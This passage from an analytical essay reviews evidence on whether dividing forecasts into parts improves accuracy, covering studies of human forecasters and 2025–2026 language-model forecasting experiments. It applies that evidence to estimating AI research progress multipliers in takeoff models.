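Almanac questions are about the present or the past, and fewer researchers have tested division on forecasts. The 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, which the Effective Altruism Forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes at length, found surprisingly little research from the preceding 25 years. Only a few studies had compared divided forecasts with those of a control group. The review describes many other proposals as resting on an "act of faith", or on the argument that a list of steps makes a forecast easier to defend.

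The comparisons that existed favoured divided estimates. Edmundson found in 1990 that people extended a series of past values more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately than when they extended the whole series by eye. Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson found in 2005 that when several unusual events affected the same period, such as a promotion and a strike in one month, people did better by estimating each event's effect separately.

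These tasks suit division because the past data show the trend and the seasonal pattern, so people can estimate each part from evidence. The review also cites Goodwin and Wright, who pointed out that division can reduce accuracy when the parts are more complex or less familiar than the whole, or when making so many judgements tires people out.

Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum (2005), in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, tested division on time series subject to opposing forces. For example, more driving increases traffic deaths, while safer cars reduce them. A forecaster can extrapolate the distance driven and the deaths per mile separately, then multiply the results. The researchers set two conditions for dividing a series this way. The forces on each part should push in one direction, and each part should be predictable with fair accuracy, which a forecaster can check on past data left out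 of the fit.

The 800 forecasts covered 12 annual series, including accidents, computer sales and cigarette production. Dividing the forecasts cut the typical percentage error by more than half in the nine series that fully or partly met the conditions, and made little difference in the other three.

The return r in takeoff models combines two opposing forces of this kind, growing research effort and the increasing difficulty of new discoveries. The second condition is harder to meet because there is little data on how quickly AI research gets more difficult, and none from a period when AI did most of the research.

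### Language models that divide forecasting questions

The forum post proposed a small experiment on divided probabilities, in which four forecasters would make about 70 forecasts in less than six hours. Language models have since made much larger experiments easy to run.

These experiments mostly use the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

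Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four models 100 forecasting questions under 38 different prompts. The control prompt simply asked for a probability. The table shows how four of the others changed the score:

| Prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Break the forecast into key events or factors, estimate each and combine | +0.007 |
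| Estimate the main components and combine (a "Fermi estimate") | +0.008 |
| Estimate each time period and combine | −0.008 |
| Start from a prior and update on each piece of information | +0.030 |

None of the three prompts that divided the question had a statistically significant effect. The standard errors imply that splitting by events improved the score by about 0.004 at most, so the null result is fairly informative for these models. The prompt about updating significantly worsened the score. In a second study with six models, a prompt written by superforecasters, which asked for the odds of the event under two or three related conditions, also significantly worsened the score, by 0.023.

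Splitting questions into parts moved the models' forecasts further from 50% without making them more accurate. The forecasts were on average 13 percentage points from 50% under the control prompt and 16 to 17 points from it under the three prompts that split the question. The models showed no sign of the multiple-stage fallacy, since their average probability was 46.0% when they split a question by events and 45.3% when they answered directly. This is only a weak test of the fallacy, because the prompt let a model list reasons to expect the event as well as requirements for it.

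All these models date from 2024 or earlier and answered without searching the web, so dividing a question could not give them new information. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used sub-questions to bring in new information. For each of 500 questions, an AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Gemini 3 Pro then read all of this and gave a final probability, which was not calculated by multiplying the sub-forecasts together.

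With sub-questions, the Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, the version with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of the resamples, which is suggestive but just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The whole gain came from better calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities matched the actual frequencies more closely. The model became slightly worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

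The design can't show how much of the gain came from division, because the sub-questions also brought extra research, done two days later. An experiment in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) suggests that extra effort alone could produce such a gain. It used a fine-tuned model and groups of ten independent runs of the same question, with no related questions. The Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, a larger improvement than Bosse and colleagues found, though the two systems differ too much for a direct comparison. A fair test of sub-questions would need a control group in which the same effort goes into the original question.

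*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results for a divided method. The system first finds a quantitative model that suits the question, such as one based on past returns for a question about a share price, and uses it to calculate a base probability. It then lists factors the model leaves out and multiplies the odds by a number for each one. For example, suppose the base probability is 20%, or odds of 0.25. If one factor doubles the odds and another multiplies them by 0.8, the final odds are 0.4, or a probability of 29%.

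The comparison was with agents that searched the web, discussed the evidence in prose and then stated a probability. The questions came from three live sources and were still open when the agents answered.

| Model | Polymarket | Kalshi | FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.134 → 0.123 | 0.103 → 0.087 | 0.127 → 0.092 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.139 → 0.127 | 0.128 → 0.107 | 0.122 → 0.121 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.160 → 0.142 | 0.170 → 0.128 | 0.167 → 0.132 |

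The divided method did better in all nine comparisons. It resembles the updating prompt that worsened forecasts in 2025, since both start from a base probability and adjust it step by step. But the older models had to make up every number in a single reply, whereas this system looked up data for the base probability and ran code to calculate it. Better data may therefore explain much of the gain.

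The system also checks whether two factors describe the same cause, and merges or drops them if they do. AI 2027's factor list had no such check, and its repeated headings probably caused most of the gap between 417 and 25.

Cao and colleagues tested probabilities, whereas Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested numerical estimates, which are closer to a progress multiplier. They gave small open models 529 questions much like those about film and wheat. The models' median error was about a factor of 70. They overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which pulled their answers towards about a million. People tend to make a similar error, which MacGregor and Armstrong hoped division would avoid.

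Six of the models answered under two prompts. Replacing a general instruction to reason step by step with one that recommended a short chain of factors divided the average error by about 1.6. But both prompts required the final number before the explanation, so the models may have used the factors more to justify the number than to determine it.

Another version required the models to list factors for a calculator to multiply. The average error was about 3.5 times larger than with the prompt that recommended factors, and the share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 52% to 67%. Adding a list of reference values, such as the world's population, made the results even worse. Fortuna and Bertalanič blame the choice of factors and say that nothing limits a product of several wrong ones. An overall guess is at least restrained by some sense of what is reasonable. Their models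 had at most 72 billion parameters and could not reason at length before answering, so stronger models may do much better.

Good sub-questions are also hard to choose in advance. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models which factual questions would matter most to a forecast, then had them make many forecasts and checked where those forecasts disagreed. In one basketball game, a model expected free throws to be decisive, but its forecasts disagreed about how often a team had forced turnovers. Across 59 games and 15 other events, the questions named in advance matched the real points of disagreement less often than a random shuffle would. For the games, the models chose the questions after reading the same scouting reports they used in the forecasts, so missing information can't explain the failure. The chosen questions may still have been useful,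 because a fact can matter even if every forecast agrees on it.

### Whether the results apply to a progress multiplier

A progress multiplier is uncertain, and people have no everyday experience of a laboratory with thousands of fast digital researchers. Both facts favour dividing the estimate into parts. But the multiplier is not extreme in MacGregor and Armstrong's sense, since even 417 has only three digits. Their rule fits other inputs to takeoff models better, such as Davidson's 10³⁶ operations for full automation.

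The parts of the multiplier are the bigger problem. Nobody has seen how much a laboratory gains from "flexible prioritization" when code takes no time to write, whereas a student in 1975 could picture a family with a camera. Such factors resemble the postcards per participant. They also have no natural upper limit, while the percentages in the film question could never exceed 100. Each of those percentages applied only to the group left by the one before, so nothing could be counted twice, but AI 2027's headings did not prevent double counting.

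Five people in the Forethought interviews gave both a direct estimate and separate gains, so MacGregor and Armstrong's pretest can be applied to their answers. Without the highest and lowest figure in each set, the direct estimates run from 3 to 10 and the products of the separate gains from 1.9 to 10. With all five included, the direct estimates cover a 13-fold range and the products almost a 1,900-fold range. The pretest therefore favours the direct estimates. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, though, and closely grouped estimates can still be wrong, as they were for the car accidents. The two methods can also agree and both be wrong. METR's open-source developers expected a speedup from AI, both task by task and overall, but it slowed them down.

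Other ways of dividing a takeoff forecast come closer to the conditions under which division worked. Kwa's estimate for Anthropic used a measured rise in code output and a share of working time, which can't exceed 100%. Effective compute divides into spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency, and forecasters can extend and check the past trend in each. Cotra was wrong about algorithmic efficiency, but she had hardly any data on it when she made her forecast, so her mistake isn't evidence against dividing effective compute this way.

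The experiments provide little evidence about how finely to divide a problem. Each compares a direct estimate with one way of dividing the problem, and none varies the number of parts. The students answered 2 sub-questions about families, 6 about film and 14 about tobacco, but the questions differed in too many other ways to show whether 14 was too many. Designers of forecasting systems have had to pick a number. *ForecastCompass* (2026), for example, instructs its agent to use at most five factors.

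An experiment with AI researchers would be much more relevant. Before METR next measures how much a newer model speeds people up on a fixed research task, it could ask some researchers to estimate the speedup directly, others to estimate it in a few parts, and others in a dozen. METR would have the measured speedup within weeks, and the parts would be about as unfamiliar to the researchers as those in a takeoff forecast.
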